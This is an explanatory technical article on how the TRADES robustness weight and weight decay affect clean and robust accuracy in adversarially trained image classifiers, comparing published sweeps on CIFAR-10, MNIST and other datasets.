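This keeps the penalty term at exactly 1% of the classification loss, although Johnson and Rim say only that it keeps the two terms at roughly the same scale. The training program has to treat λₖ as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise *R* cancels and the penalty has no effect. Each step then points in the direction that reduces log(loss) + 0.01 log *R*. Multiplying *R* by 100 would not change this direction, so the base value of 0.01 avoids the unit problems that affect μ. It still sets a trade-off, in which a small percentage change in the classification loss counts 100 times as much as the same percentage change in *R*.

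On MNIST, the resulting network had 99.53% clean accuracy. Johnson and Rim measured attack size as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm. At 0.02, the network's AutoAttack accuracy was 98.97%, against 99.02% for training with forty-step PGD and 98.63% for ordinary training. At 0.15, it was 60.3%, well below the 76.0% for PGD training but above the 17.5% for ordinary training. Fixed coefficients had also improved robustness, but clean accuracy was 1–2% lower than with ordinary training. Johnson and Rim also randomized the size of the shift, lowered the learning rate over time and kept the best of 25 random starts, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery in clean accuracy came from rescaling.

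## What happens to accuracy and robustness as the robustness weight rises?

As the robustness weight β rises, clean accuracy falls, while robust accuracy climbs quickly, levels off and then declines slightly. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has usually peaked at a β between 9 and 18, and the peak comes at larger values for wider networks. The usual value of 6 comes from the 2019 paper that introduced TRADES, although the sweep in that paper ended at 5.

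### How TRADES divides robust error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right until an attacker alters them:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The accuracies given earlier for their large CIFAR-10 network imply that raising β from 1 to 6 increased natural error by 3.7 points, from 11.4% to 15.1%, and reduced boundary error by 11.2 points, from 39.5% to 28.3%.

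Minimizing natural error can maximize robust error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because an attacker can't change its answer. In this example, a β near zero favors the first classifier and a very large β favors the second.

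Training cannot minimize either error directly, because a count of mistakes gives no useful gradient. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on robust error that replaces the counts with smooth losses. The bound combines the ordinary classification loss with a term that compares the model's scores on the clean and altered inputs. It holds for every positive value of λ, which is 1/β, so it does not identify a best weight. They also drop a transformation from the bound to simplify training, and rely on λ to make up for it. Researchers therefore have to find the right β by experiment.

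For more than two classes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions match and grows as they separate. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the altered one. Its classification loss is 0.105 and its KL is 0.226. A second model, less confident on the clean image, gives 0.7 and 0.6, with a classification loss of 0.357 and a KL of 0.022. At β = 1 the first model has the lower total loss, 0.332 against 0.378. At β = 6 the second does, 0.486 against 1.463. The preference switches at β = 1.23, although both models do equally well on the altered image. A higher β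 can therefore lead training to lower the model's confidence on clean images without making it any better on attacked ones.

A weight of β = 1 is light for TRADES, as the same numbers show. PGD adversarial training would give both models a loss of 0.511, the cross-entropy on the altered image. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proves that in the two-class case the TRADES loss at β = 1 never exceeds this adversarial loss if the attack makes the correct class less likely.

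### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues repeat the following steps until training ends:

1. Read a batch of 128 images and compute the model's predictions for them.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image.
3. Take ten gradient steps of size 0.007 that increase the KL between the clean prediction and the prediction on the altered image. After each step, move the image back inside the radius of 0.031 if it has left.
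4. Compute the classification loss on the clean images, using the labels, and the KL between the clean and altered predictions, which needs no labels.
5. Average the classification loss plus β times the KL over the batch, and adjust the weights by one step to reduce it.

The noise in the second step is only about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale, but the search can't start without it. At the clean image, the KL is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The search uses only the sign of the gradient, which multiplying by β doesn't change. β therefore affects how the weights are updated, but not which altered image the search finds for a given set of weights.

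An attack that increases KL divergence is a poor test of a trained model's robustness. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) attacked a TRADES model with twenty steps of PGD. The model's accuracy was 68.9% when the attack increased KL divergence and 52.8% when it increased cross-entropy.

### The original sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. They tested ten values of β from 0.1 to 5, using forty-step PGD on MNIST and twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The table shows seven of the ten values.

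| β | MNIST clean | MNIST robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 99.35% | 93.21% | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 99.29% | 95.45% | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 99.24% | 95.57% | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by another 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. Between 4 and 5, clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.4, a gain about as large as the reported variation between runs. That variation was greatest at β = 0.1, where it exceeded a point. On MNIST, robust accuracy had stopped rising by β = 4, and clean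 accuracy hardly changed, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to β and works well from 1 to 10, and they use 1 and 6 in their main experiments. The sweep supports only half of that range. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising at the highest β tested, so the sweep doesn't show where it peaks.

### Where robust accuracy peaks

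Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the range of β to 15. For ResNet-10, a smaller relative of ResNet-18 with 4.9 million weights, they chose the β that gave the best accuracy under twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They also tested the models with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

| β | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
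|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64% | 41.12% | 16.52% |
| 0.5 | 84.00% | 46.16% | 34.40% |
| 1 | 83.69% | 45.61% | 35.27% |
| 3 | 80.20% | 49.84% | 42.53% |
| 5 | 78.39% | 50.22% | 44.40% |
| 7 | 76.74% | 50.05% | 45.04% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 50.06% | 45.38% |
| 11 | 74.46% | 49.39% | 44.86% |
| 13 | 73.46% | 49.18% | 45.09% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 48.85% | 44.80% |

Clean accuracy falls with each increase in β, most steeply between 1 and 5. Robust accuracy, measured under PGD, is highest at β = 9, but it varies unevenly and by only about half a point between 7 and 13, so 9 is better read as the middle of a plateau than as an exact optimum. Between 1 and 3, the model gains two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Between 5 and 9, it gains about a third of a point for each point lost. From 9 to 15, it loses 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy.

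The location of the peak depends on the attack. Under FGSM, the best β is 5. A weak attack misses many changes that would succeed, so its results depend more on clean accuracy, which favors a lower β. In an extreme case from Zhang and colleagues, under an attack that found few successful changes, the β = 1 model scored 84.4% and the β = 6 model 81.6%, the reverse of their order under PGD.

Wu, Gao and colleagues ran a more reliable sweep, using AutoAttack and averaging three runs for each value. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy was 46.9% at β = 3, 48.0% at 6 and 48.5% at 9, then stayed between 48.2% and 48.4% at 12 and 15 before falling to 47.7% at 18 and 47.6% at 21. Clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.0% over the whole range. For this network, increasing β from 6 to 9 raised robust accuracy by half a point and lowered clean accuracy by two points, so someone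 who values both may reasonably stay at 6.

### Why more weight stops helping

Wu, Gao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the difficulty of minimizing the robustness term, since a network can respond very differently to attacked and clean images. A more direct explanation follows from measurements in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which defines perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose predicted class stays the same throughout the allowed radius, whether or not that class is correct. An input counts toward robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable. The robustness term in TRADES does not use the label, so it encourages only stability and does not penalize a wrong prediction that the attack leaves unchanged.

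They trained WideResNet-34, a 34-layer network whose width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer, with width factors of 1, 5 and 10. For each width, they tried β = 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, with three runs per setting, and attacked the models with twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The table shows results for the lowest β, the β with the best robust accuracy, and the highest β.

| Width | β | Clean | Stable | Robust |
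|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 1 | 21 | 68.95% | 75.17% | 46.26% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 5 | 21 | 79.25% | 74.15% | 55.31% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |
| 10 | 21 | 81.74% | 72.11% | 56.07% |

Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of inputs on which the model is stable but wrong. At width 1, this share grows by 7.4 points, from 21.5% at β = 6 to 28.9% at β = 21, while stability rises by only 5.8. Robust accuracy therefore falls, and the extra weight only makes the network more consistent in its errors. At width 10, stability rises by 4.9 points and the stable but wrong share by 3.0, so robust accuracy rises too. The wide network benefits from a larger β because it loses much less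 clean accuracy, 3.2 points over this range against 7.3 for the narrow one.

### Why wide networks need more weight

At any fixed β, stability fell as the network became wider. At β = 6, the network of width 10 was slightly less robust than the one of width 5, despite its better clean accuracy. Keeping β at 6 rather than raising it lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points at width 1, 1.2 at width 5 and 2.25 at width 10. A β tuned on a small network can therefore be too low for a large one. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues tuned β on ResNet-18 and then used it to train WideResNet-34 at width 10.

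Wu, Chen and colleagues use the input gradient of the loss to explain the drop in stability. They prove that this gradient is at most of the order of √(*mH*) for a fully connected ReLU network of width *m* and depth *H* whose weights stay close to their starting values. This upper bound does not show that the gradient grows with width, and the weights of practical networks move further from their starting values. The paper's measurements during TRADES training on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because the wider networks generally had larger gradients near the training images.

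However, the gain from a larger β depends on the attack. At width 10, raising β from 6 to 18 increased accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD in a repeated test, 1.4 under FAB and 0.4 under Square Attack. The gain was 0.55 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. At width 1, accuracy under this attack was highest at β = 6, the lowest value tested. Accuracy under PGD therefore overstates the benefit of a large β, though the widest network still did best at β = 18 under all four attacks.

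The pattern extends to other datasets and network designs, with some exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the width-10 network's accuracy under PGD rose from 30.5% at β = 6 to 33.0% at β = 18. For DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, β values of 6, 12 and 18 were tested, and the best was 6 for a narrow version and 12 for a wide one.

The implicit β of 1 in PGD adversarial training behaves in the same way. Wu, Chen and colleagues varied it between 1 and 2. Accuracy under PGD was highest at 1.25 for width 1, 1.75 for width 5 and 2 for width 10. In the widest network, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Since 2 was the largest value tried, the best value for that network may be higher.

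The best β also depends on the other parts of the loss. When Wu, Gao and colleagues added a reward for predictions that spread probability over several classes, the best β in their sweep moved from 9 to 21, the largest value tried. Robust accuracy was 48.7% at 12, 48.4% at 15, 48.7% at 18 and 49.0% at 21. These differences are close to the variation between runs, so the exact peak is uncertain. Much of the shift is probably a change of scale, because predictions that are more spread out differ less from each other. This makes the KL smaller, so β must be larger to have the same effect. Clean accuracy was about 81% both with the reward at β = 21 and without it at β = 6, but robust accuracy was one point higher with the reward. When they measured disagreement by squared differences between probabilities instead of KL, they followed earlier work and used β = 4 for the basic method.

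The best β may also depend on the norm used to bound the attack. Ma and colleagues could not get reasonable robustness from TRADES against Euclidean attacks. One possible reason they give is that they had tuned β on maximum-norm attacks.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six values of β on a wide network is expensive, so Wu, Chen and colleagues designed a method that learns the target from a small one. Their Width Adjusted Regularization assumes that the best ratio between the classification loss and the robustness loss, before multiplying by β, is roughly the same at every width. They first tune β on a thin network and record this ratio, ζ, at the end of training. While the wide network trains, they update its weight by the rule

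$$\beta_t=\max\Big(\beta_{t-1}+0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\text{classification loss}}{\text{robustness loss}}\Big),\ 0\Big)$$

The rule raises β when the ratio of classification loss to robustness loss falls below ζ. A wider network is less stable at a given β, so the rule gives it a larger β. Johnson and Rim's rescaling rule also computes a coefficient from two losses, but it keeps the penalty's share of the total loss constant, whereas this rule lets the share grow until the losses themselves reach the target ratio.

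Wu, Chen and colleagues tuned a network with a width factor of 0.5, which took 18 GPU hours and gave β = 6 and ζ = 30. They then applied the rule to three larger networks. At width 10, β ended at 16.4 and accuracy under PGD was 56.46%, in 50 GPU hours including the tuning. Trying six fixed values of β took 192 hours, and the best, β = 18, gave 56.43%. Reusing β = 6 from the small network without further tuning took 50 hours and gave 54.18%. At widths 1 and 5, the rule ended at β = 9.1 and 14.4 and again matched the best fixed value.

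The assumption that ζ carries over has been tested on only three networks, all of one design. The rule can also change β quickly. If the ratio stayed one unit below ζ, β would grow by 0.1 at each update, or by 10 after a hundred updates. Wu, Chen and colleagues report that the step of 0.1 needs no tuning.

Under AutoAttack, their network of width 10 reached 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model on the public leaderboard. The larger β may not account for the whole difference, because they also changed how the learning rate falls late in training to reduce overfitting.

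### What a narrow sensitivity table can show

Many later methods add a further term to TRADES and test its coefficient over a short range. TRADES-SDI, from Fakorede and colleagues, is a good example. It rewards the model for separating the correct class from the others on an attacked image:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k(p_k-p_y)^2}{C-1}}$$

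$p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to class *k* on the attacked image, $p_y$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class, and *C* is the number of classes. The reward applies only when the model still classifies the attacked image correctly. Fakorede and colleagues call the new coefficient β, but it is written γ here to avoid confusion with the robustness weight.

As γ rose from 1 to 5 on WideResNet-34 at width 10, clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.2%, and accuracy under PGD stayed between 57.3% and 57.5%. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 53.4% at γ = 1 to 54.2% at γ = 3 and was 54.1% at γ = 5. Users of the method can expect similar results from any value in this range.

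We can infer little from the table about γ = 20 or 100. A very large reward for images that the model already classifies correctly could draw training away from the ones it gets wrong, and none of the values tested is large enough to reveal this. The sweeps of β show that a short range can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' results for β from 1 to 5 show no sign of a peak. In the sweep by Wu, Gao and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy varies by only a third of a point for β between 9 and 15, so a table of those values alone would suggest that β hardly matters. At the next value, β = 18, AutoAttack accuracy is 0.7 points lower, and clean accuracy falls throughout the sweep.

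### Is 6 still the usual value?

In 2026, β = 6 was still a common choice for comparisons. Teymourian and colleagues used it in all their TRADES experiments because the original paper recommended it. But *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a comparison of architectures, pre-training and training methods, used β = 1, on the grounds that tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage over classic adversarial training, which has no such coefficient. This treats the two methods evenly, but on CIFAR-10 a β of 1 is well below the weights at which TRADES is most robust.

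The strongest recent models differ from earlier ones far more in their training data than in their loss. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe the leading recipe as TRADES combined with large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. A group of models published between 2023 and 2025 uses this recipe. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues train WideResNets of width 10 with 28 and 34 layers, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They use 1, 20 or 50 million synthetic images, at ε = 8/255 with ten PGD steps. They also add a loss term, with its own coefficient, that aligns the classifier's internal features with those of the diffusion model.

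In the 2021 sweep, the best β for WideResNets of this width was well above 6, but those networks trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Extra data may shift the best value, and so may the added alignment term. The only evidence here for a larger β with more data is indirect. With additional unlabeled images, Width Adjusted Regularization reached 60.02% under AutoAttack on a 28-layer network of width 10, half a point above the best earlier result that Wu, Chen and colleagues list for that network. A β of 6 therefore remains a convention that makes papers comparable, and a new combination of network and data still needs its own sweep.

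## How sensitive is robustness to weight decay?

Doubling or halving the weight decay λ can change robust accuracy by several points, often with little effect on clean accuracy. In PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six points. Robust accuracy falls again at larger values, and the best λ differs between datasets, networks and training schedules.

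### The effect in PGD adversarial training

Pang and colleagues collected the training settings of 21 papers on robust CIFAR-10 models. Nine used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 10⁻⁴. They then trained WideResNet-34 against PGD at ε = 8/255 with each value and kept all other settings fixed. Training lasted 110 epochs, with batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 105. The table gives the results for each run's best checkpoint, the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

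| Width | Weight decay | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

AutoAttack accuracy rises by 5.8 points at width 10 and 5.7 points at width 20 between the lowest and highest weight decay. Clean accuracy varies by less than a point at either width. Tuning the width-10 network on clean accuracy would therefore lead to a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a loss of 3.5 points of robust accuracy.

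These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Pang and colleagues trained a TRADES model of width 10 five times, and its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The differences are also larger than the effects of most other settings in the study. Label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, added at most 0.8 points, and warming up the learning rate or the radius changed the result by less than half a point.

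Two faster methods, FastAT and FreeAT, were less sensitive to weight decay than PGD training. FastAT trains on single-step attacks, and FreeAT uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. Raising λ from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy by 1.1 points for FastAT, 1.4 for FreeAT and 3.5 for PGD training.

The best weight decay also depends on the activation function. With four alternatives to ReLU, including tanh, a value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ made ResNet-18 much worse, so Pang and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for those networks.

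### How weight decay can reverse a comparison

A gap of several points is as large as the improvements reported for many new training methods, so it can distort comparisons between methods such as TRADES and PGD training. Pang and colleagues trained the width-10 network with both at ε = 8/255. The next table shows TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy minus that of PGD training, so a positive number means TRADES did better.

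| | TRADES at 2 × 10⁻⁴ (50.94%) | TRADES at 5 × 10⁻⁴ (53.83%) |
|---|---|---|
| **PGD training at 2 × 10⁻⁴ (48.72%)** | +2.22 | +5.11 |
| **PGD training at 5 × 10⁻⁴ (52.19%)** | −1.25 | +1.64 |

TRADES outperforms PGD training when both use the same weight decay. If only PGD training gets a larger weight decay, TRADES appears worse, and if only TRADES gets it, its advantage appears three times as large as at equal decay.

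Researchers have made a comparison like the misleading one in the lower left cell. Zhang and colleagues trained TRADES with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and reported 56.6% accuracy under PGD. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for PGD training, stopped it early and reached 56.8%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent improvements over PGD training. Pang and colleagues attribute part of that strong result to the training settings.

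The size of the reversal also depends on the mode of batch normalization. A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales its inputs to a standard mean and variance. In training mode it computes these statistics from the current batch, and in evaluation mode it uses running averages. The figures above come from networks kept in training mode during the search for attacks. In evaluation mode, PGD training with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is ahead of TRADES with 2 × 10⁻⁴ by only 0.4 points.

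Pang and colleagues write that the larger weight decay improves TRADES by about 4 points under AutoAttack and about 1 point on clean images. Their tables support this only for the width-20 network in evaluation mode. In the other five matched pairs, the AutoAttack gain is between 2.0 and 3.0 points, and clean accuracy sometimes falls.

### Why a larger weight decay might help

The best-supported explanation is that weight decay delays robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test set while it keeps rising on the training set. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four image datasets. In their CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8/255, test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. TRADES models overfit too, with robust accuracy falling from 55.9% to 49.4% in one run.

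The training curves from Pang and colleagues show that networks with smaller weight decay learn faster at first and start to overfit sooner. Delayed overfitting cannot be the whole reason for the gain from larger weight decay, because the accuracies in the first table come from each run's best checkpoint, before most of the damage from overfitting. They also tested this directly by moving the learning rate drops for the two smaller values of λ earlier, to epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Clean accuracy then matched the run at 5 × 10⁻⁴, but robust accuracy was still lower.

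Pang and colleagues also suggest that a suitable weight decay enlarges the margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary. They plotted slices of the input space around a few images, with one axis along a PGD perturbation and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was larger with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than with 10⁻⁴. The plots show the gain in robustness but do not explain it, because robustness means a larger distance to the boundary in the attacker's direction.

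A third possibility is that weight decay changes the effective learning rate in networks with normalization layers, which include most modern image classifiers. If such a layer follows a set of weights *w*, doubling *w* doesn't change the network's predictions, because the layer scales the doubled values back. Only the direction of *w* affects the predictions. Doubling *w* also halves the gradient with respect to *w*. Since the gradient is half as large and *w* is twice as long, one training step turns the direction of *w* by only a quarter as much.

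Weight decay controls how long *w* becomes. Moving along *w* does not change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to *w*. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η adds η²‖*g*‖² to the squared length of *w*. Weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖*w*‖². When the two amounts balance, the size of a step relative to the weights is

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

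At η = 0.1, this is 0.45% for λ = 10⁻⁴ and 1% for λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴. The larger weight decay turns the network's weights 2.2 times as far per step, as would a fivefold increase in the learning rate. Momentum changes these numbers, and a short run may end before it reaches the balance.

The arithmetic is sound under these assumptions, but its connection to robustness is a conjecture. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by D'Angelo and colleagues that links the product ηλ to an implicit penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. A smaller Jacobian would make outputs less sensitive to small changes in the input. Pang and colleagues do not discuss effective learning rates, and their weight decay runs do not separate the effect of λ from that of ηλ. Training with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.02 could separate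 them, because it gives the same ηλ as λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.1. If the effective learning rate is the cause, most of the gain in robustness should disappear.

The same argument weakens the usual explanation of weight decay, that smaller weights make a smoother function. If normalization follows a layer, small weights can represent any function that large weights can. The penalty directly limits the function only where no normalization follows, as in the final layer that produces the logits.

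### What happens above the best value

Pang and colleagues tabulate three weight decay values for WideResNet-34, and robust accuracy is still rising at the largest, 5 × 10⁻⁴. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tested values above and below that. Their network, DS-Net, passes its input through four types of building block in parallel and learns how much each contributes. They trained it with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 and tested it with twenty-step PGD.

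| Weight decay | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.50% | 48.28% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.00% | 49.69% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.39% | 54.14% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 84.06% | 52.67% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.75% | 49.69% |

Raising λ from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁴ lowers robust accuracy by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Decreasing it to 4 × 10⁻⁴ reduces robust accuracy by the same amount but clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. With this network, a 20% error in λ can matter more than the choice between TRADES and PGD training.

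The peak is surprisingly sharp. In the runs by Pang and colleagues, it took a 2.5-fold increase in λ to gain 4.5 points under PGD. Du and colleagues' model selection may have exaggerated the difference. They took every model one epoch after the first learning-rate drop, a rule that suited their default weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Since weight decay affects how quickly a network learns and overfits, models trained with other values may have performed best at a different epoch. AutoAttack results would also be more reliable than these PGD figures.

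Rice and colleagues went much further, testing weight decays of 0.0005, 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.005 shrinks the weights by about 18% per epoch unless the loss gradient offsets it. At 0.05 the shrinkage is 86% per epoch. At 5 the penalty halves every weight at each step, leaving about a thousandth of its starting size after ten steps, so the network has little chance of learning anything.

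In these experiments, penalties on the squared weights or on their absolute values did not beat early stopping, and adding one to early stopping tended to bring no significant improvement. This seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, but the lowest value on the coarse grid, 0.0005, is the highest in their table. The grid would therefore miss any gain from smaller values, as well as a peak between 0.0005 and 0.005.

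Some networks do have such a peak. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) searched a finer grid for WideResNet-28 at width 10, trained against seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The best fixed weight decay was 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, well above the value at which DS-Net had already lost several points of robust accuracy. The network overfitted at smaller values, while at larger ones it could no longer fit the attacked training images, and robust accuracy fell. Even at the best value, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise late in training.

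### Adaptive Weight Decay

Ghiasi and colleagues argue that no fixed λ works well throughout training, because the balance between the classification loss and the penalty keeps changing. When the gradient of the classification loss is large, the penalty hardly affects the weights, and when it is small, the penalty can dominate. Their method, Adaptive Weight Decay, changes λ at every step to hold the ratio between the two gradients at a chosen constant, $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$. Each step works as follows:

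1. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the classification loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights $w_t$.
2. Set this step's weight decay to

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

3. Smooth it with the previous average: $\bar\lambda_t=0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1}+0.9\,\lambda_t$.
4. Update the weights: $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(g_t+\bar\lambda_t w_t)$.

Suppose the weights have length 10, the gradient has length 0.5, and $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ is 0.022, the best value for CIFAR-10. Then λₜ is 0.022 × 0.5/10 = 0.0011. If the previous average was 0.0010, the new average is 0.00109. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient moves the weights by 0.05 and the decay moves them by 0.00109, 2.2% as far. If the next gradient is a tenth as long and the weights have hardly changed, λₜ drops to 0.00011 and the average to 0.00021. The average follows λₜ closely because the newest value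 counts for 90% of it.

As in Johnson and Rim's rescaling rule, the program treats the coefficient as a constant when it computes gradients. This avoids second derivatives, and the two lengths take almost no time to compute.

Ghiasi and colleagues compared the method with fixed weight decay on six datasets at ε = 8/255. They used WideResNet-28-10 for the two CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and ResNet-18 for the other three. They tuned the coefficients of both methods for robustness, trying up to twice as many values for fixed weight decay, and chose checkpoints using a held-out tenth of the training images.

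| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Best $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 0.022 | 84.31% | 87.08% | 45.19% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 60.15% | 61.39% | 22.53% | 27.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 0.017 | 47.87% | 48.46% | 16.73% | 19.74% |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 0.024 | 92.04% | 93.04% | 44.16% | 47.10% |
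| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 0.014 | 83.96% | 85.42% | 78.73% | 79.24% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 0.067 | 90.98% | 90.39% | 32.35% | 39.22% |

Robust accuracy improved on every dataset, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and clean accuracy improved on all but one. $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ also transfers better between datasets than a fixed λ, since its best value varies by a factor of less than five, compared with 10,000 for the fixed λ. For someone starting on a new dataset, this may matter more than the gain in accuracy.

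The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, though. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% using PGD training with a fixed weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, more than Adaptive Weight Decay reached here. Their network was six layers deeper, and Ghiasi and colleagues trained on only nine tenths of the training data, but the learning rate schedule may matter too. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve, and Rice and colleagues had found that smooth schedules gave a lower peak in robust accuracy than sudden drops. Adaptive Weight Decay may therefore be making up for a schedule that handles overfitting badly, and it could help less with a better one.

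The adaptive models also have much smaller weights. On CIFAR-10, the norm of the weight vector was 7.1, compared with 35.6 under the best fixed decay. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights may help the models generalize. The adaptive CIFAR-10 model also has a lower value of the fixed-decay objective, 0.08 against 0.58, although it was not trained to minimize it.

However, almost all of that difference comes from the penalty. With λ = 0.00089, the penalty is 0.56 for the fixed-decay model and 0.02 for the adaptive one, which leaves classification losses of about 0.02 and 0.06. The fixed-decay model fits the training images more closely and does worse on the test set, which is consistent with more overfitting. In a network with normalization layers, shrinking the normalized weights could also remove most of the penalty without changing any predictions. The lower total is therefore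 not evidence that the adaptive method found a better classifier.

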